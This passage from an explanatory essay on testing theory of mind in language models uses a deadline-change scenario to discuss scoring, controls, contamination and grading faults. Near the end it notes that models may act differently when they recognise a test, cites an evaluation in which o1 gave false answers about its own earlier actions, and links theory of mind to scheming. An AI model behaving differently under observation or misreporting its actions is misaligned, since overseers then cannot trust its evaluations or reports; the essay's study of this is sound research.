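Suppose that whenever Ana left early and the model named neither new date, it said Friday. Its spoken lines are then right 77% of the time. If it also gets 97% of the beliefs, 88% of the predictions and 70% of the actions right, its average is 83%. But if it answers every request correctly, in all versions and both twins, in only 31 of the 100 scenes, it scores 31% on a stricter measure that counts only those scenes. Chen and colleagues trace this kind of measure to the ToMi paper, where it is called story accuracy.

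If the errors were scattered at random, fewer than one scene in 100 would be entirely correct. This model's errors must therefore cluster in particular scenes, and the researcher should read those scenes to see what they have in common. With only 100 scenes, the 31% figure could be off by about nine points in either direction by chance.

| Measure | Only plays the role | Answers from everything | Takes the perspective | Invented model |
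|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of access on the date (points) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 57 |
| Effect of persona on hedging (points) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Net use (points) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 32 |
| Permitted use | 0% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Scenes with everything right | 0% | 0% | 100% | 31% |

The invented model usually follows what Ana heard, but about a third of the time it has her announce a date she missed. No single measure would show this. A model can get low net use by ignoring the new date altogether, and high permitted use by always repeating it. An access effect of 57 points is also ambiguous, because a model would get the same score if it never leaked the new date and named it in only 57% of the lines in which Ana knew it.

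The persona also has a small effect on how often Ana names the new date. Cautious Ana has a net use of 28 points, compared with 36 for blunt Ana, and her permitted use is lower by the same eight points. She names the date less often whether or not she has heard it, so her lower net use doesn't show that caution helps the model respect what she doesn't know.

### Controls and the explanations they rule out

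A model could still do well on this test for reasons other than perspective-taking, and it could do badly for reasons unrelated to Ana's mind. Each of these controls addresses one such explanation:

| Control | In the deadline story | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Twin scenes | The deadline moves to Wednesday in one scene and Tuesday in the other | The model guessed the hidden date |
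| Fresh stories | New scenes that have never been online | The model remembers the story and its answer |
| Reworded formats | The call as a transcript, a chat log or a list of events | The model succeeds only with one layout or phrase |
| Comprehension checks | When is the work due now? Who was still on the call? | The model lost track of the facts |
| Non-mental matched task | Which date is on a plan printed before the change? | The model only detects outdated records |
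| No-persona and demographics-only baselines | The same requests with no description of Ana, or with only her age and gender | The detailed persona gets credit for what the model does anyway |
| Unseen partner | David also leaves early, but he reads the minutes every evening | The model follows a fixed habit, such as messaging anyone who leaves |
| Internal intervention | The experimenter alters the model's internal signal that Ana left | The model contains the information but doesn't use it |

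Even new test stories can become training data. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which a company updates a closed model on the examples it failed. This raises the score without adding the ability being tested, just as a program can answer more multiplication problems from a longer table without being able to multiply. They recommend testing openly available models that stay frozen. This makes results easier to repeat, but it would exclude most of the models that did not reveal hidden facts in Zhang's experiments. For closed models, it is safer to write new scenes for every round of testing and record the exact model version.

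A new story can also have a predictable answer. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Asked where Anne will look, a model might answer "the kitchen" because forks are usually there. Similarly, deadlines often fall on Fridays, so in half the scenes the deadline should move from Wednesday to Friday. A preference for Friday will then help in some scenes and hurt in others.

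A test item's wording can give away the answer or suggest a wrong one. Hu and colleagues criticise an item in which a hard drive's label is "confusingly" wrong. The word leads the reader to expect confusion, even though the character's boss then tells her to ignore the label. "Unfortunately, Ana had already left" would give a similar hint. Layout can matter as much as wording. Zhang found that a new layout alone made Gemma-4-31B reveal speech it had previously withheld.

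Comprehension checks separate errors about facts from errors about minds. Hu and colleagues ask test makers to state what a task requires besides reasoning about minds, such as knowing that you can see what is inside a transparent bag, and to test those requirements separately. Researchers should report results both with and without the scenes a model misunderstood, because the scenes it understood may be the easiest.

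The printed plan is a version of the photograph task that Sahin and colleagues used. If a model does equally well with Ana and the printout, its score isn't evidence of an ability specific to minds. The researcher can separate the two cases by adding that Ana already knew when the lab closes, because she might then doubt the Friday date, which a printout can't do. There may be no single right answer about what she would tell the client, so the researcher would have to ask a group of people what they expect.

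Any claim about persona prompts needs a baseline. If the effect of access is 57 points both with and without the persona, the persona contributed nothing to perspective-taking. When the aim is to predict a real person, the baseline should be a few demographic facts, since these did almost as well as a full record for the digital twins.

David is a control for the action request. An assistant that messages everyone who leaves a call early would look considerate in Ana's case, but it would also send David news he will read that evening anyway. Riemer and colleagues object that most benchmarks can't directly test how a model adapts to a new partner. The assistant should therefore have to learn David's habit from earlier exchanges. If the prompt states the rule, the request mainly tests whether the model follows instructions.

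Internal interventions require access to a model's weights, but they could show whether the four requests depend on the same information. If altering one internal signal changes the belief, the prediction, the line and the message together, the model probably uses a shared record of what Ana knows. If only the stated belief changes, the model can answer questions about Ana using information that doesn't affect what it says as her. Hu and colleagues caution that researchers using these methods still need a definition of theory of mind to decide which signals count as part of it.

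### Faults in the tests themselves

Some test items have a wrong or doubtful official answer. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports answers from 510 people to questions from BigToM, covering the first 100 items of each of six types. Average agreement was 94% on one type, in which a character forms a false belief from what they see or miss, but only 68% on another, in which people had to infer a true belief from what the character did. Items with less than 90% agreement often had incoherent stories or debatable options, and the paper left them out of its experiments. Chung and colleagues removed 50 other BigToM items because the stories didn't mention the event the official answer depended on.

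However, removing every disputed item would also remove some well-written ones. People may disagree because a story is badly written, or because the situation is ambiguous, as many situations at work are. If the story is well written, a test could keep the item and compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers.

Agreement among people doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. CRAE gives the example of a crying actor. Most people would say the actor is showing sadness, but the actor probably doesn't feel sad. A test that treats the popular answer as correct measures whether someone shares the general opinion.

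A further problem with multiple-choice tests is that their writers tend to make the wrong options shorter than the right one. *ToMATO* (2025) avoids this by taking its wrong options from other thoughts the same character had during the conversation.

Open-ended replies need a grader, and language models are unreliable graders. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written reasoning on other kinds of task, human labels matched the model judge's in only 73.8% of the 107 cases it judged. The program that extracted answers also marked right answers wrong in 15 cases because it picked up a stray letter "A". In tests of theory of mind, the judge's accuracy may also depend on its own theory of mind, as Chen and colleagues point out.

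Narrow questions are easier to grade. Zhang used fixed rules to detect whether a reply named the hidden object or place, and people who labelled the replies agreed with the rules in 773 of 782 cases. Similar rules can detect dates in replies to the deadline story, though they would have to recognise phrases such as "the middle of the week". Deciding whether Ana sounds cautious would still take human judgment.

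Missing replies can also distort a score. Anthropic's content filter withheld 65 of the 3,936 replies that Zhang requested from Claude Opus 5.5, and Zhang counted them as not using the hidden fact. Counting empty replies this way could understate how often a model uses the fact, but here it changed the main results by at most 0.1 points.

Without results from people, a model's score is hard to judge. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is near perfect. People should receive the same full transcript as the model and be free to reread it. They should write Ana's line as well as answer questions about her, and some may also mention Wednesday by mistake. A small group wouldn't be enough, because human scores are noisy. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* examined the Hinting Task, a test of indirect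 speech that meets both of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria. In people without a clinical diagnosis, the average correlation between two sittings was only 0.53.

A model may also recognise a test and track what Ana knows more carefully than it would in real use. Asking it whether it noticed the test may not help, because its answer could be false. Aoshima and Akiyama describe an Apollo Research evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 gave false answers about its own earlier actions.

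A better test would place the call among an assistant's routine jobs and check the log for a message to Ana. This would also test whether the model considers what she knows unprompted. An assistant that remembers Ana left early only when someone asks about it would be of little use to her. Hu and colleagues note that people readily attribute goals and feelings even to moving shapes, whereas language models often need a cue.

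### Whether "genuine" has a testable meaning

Some people will object that no test could settle whether a model's perspective-taking is genuine. A sceptic can dismiss any success as imitation, and an enthusiast can blame any failure on the test. This is a fair complaint about the word, but the dispute also contains several claims that an experiment could contradict:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
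|---|---|
| The model knows what Ana believes | It gives the wrong date when asked |
| What it says as Ana depends on what she could know | It leaks the new date, or fails to use it after she has heard it |
| It uses one account of her mind throughout | It states her belief correctly but sends the wrong message |
| It works the way people do | Its errors, or the mathematical model that best fits its choices, differ from people's |

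In the strictest sense that Hu and colleagues define, a model has theory of mind only if it uses the same computation as people and that computation is a theory of how mental states cause actions. Muchovej and colleagues require only a coherent, abstract and consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not it resembles people's. The second standard is more useful for now, because researchers can apply it without first settling how people reason about mental states. Few would say that a calculator can't multiply just because it doesn't multiply as a child does.

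A large enough lookup table could pass any finite test, so no set of scenes can prove that a model has such an account. But the table would need an entry for every combination of person, date, layout and request, and would fail on any it lacked. The more new combinations a model handles correctly, the less plausible it is that the model relies on such a table. Anyone who accepts that a model has passed all these tests but still calls the result imitation should say what else would be different if the perspective-taking were genuine.

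How much of this matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants its assistant to warn Ana needs it to behave reliably in the situations its staff will meet, however the model does this. Hu and colleagues accept that developers may want the harshest tests when mistakes could hurt users. Scientists who want to isolate theory of mind need simpler tests, because a model can fail a test with a complicated story for many other reasons.

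Passing every version of the deadline story would still leave much unproved. The story is about knowledge and belief, and Ackerman notes that results on these may not extend to desires, intentions or emotions. The story also supplies almost everything the model needs to know about Ana, so it tests whether the model can set Wednesday aside, but not whether it can infer what a real project manager wants or fears. A model that succeeds with three people on a short call might still fail with twelve people over a month of email.

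Finally, a pass wouldn't show what a model will use the ability for. The assistant has to know that Ana still believes Friday to warn her, but an agent hiding the change from her would need to know the same thing. This is why Aoshima and Akiyama want safety evaluations to measure theory of mind. They tested open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI and found that accuracy fell as the questions about mental states became harder. They concluded that none of the models could yet scheme in this way. Those results, from June 2025, predate all the models that kept their characters' secrets in Zhang's experiments.
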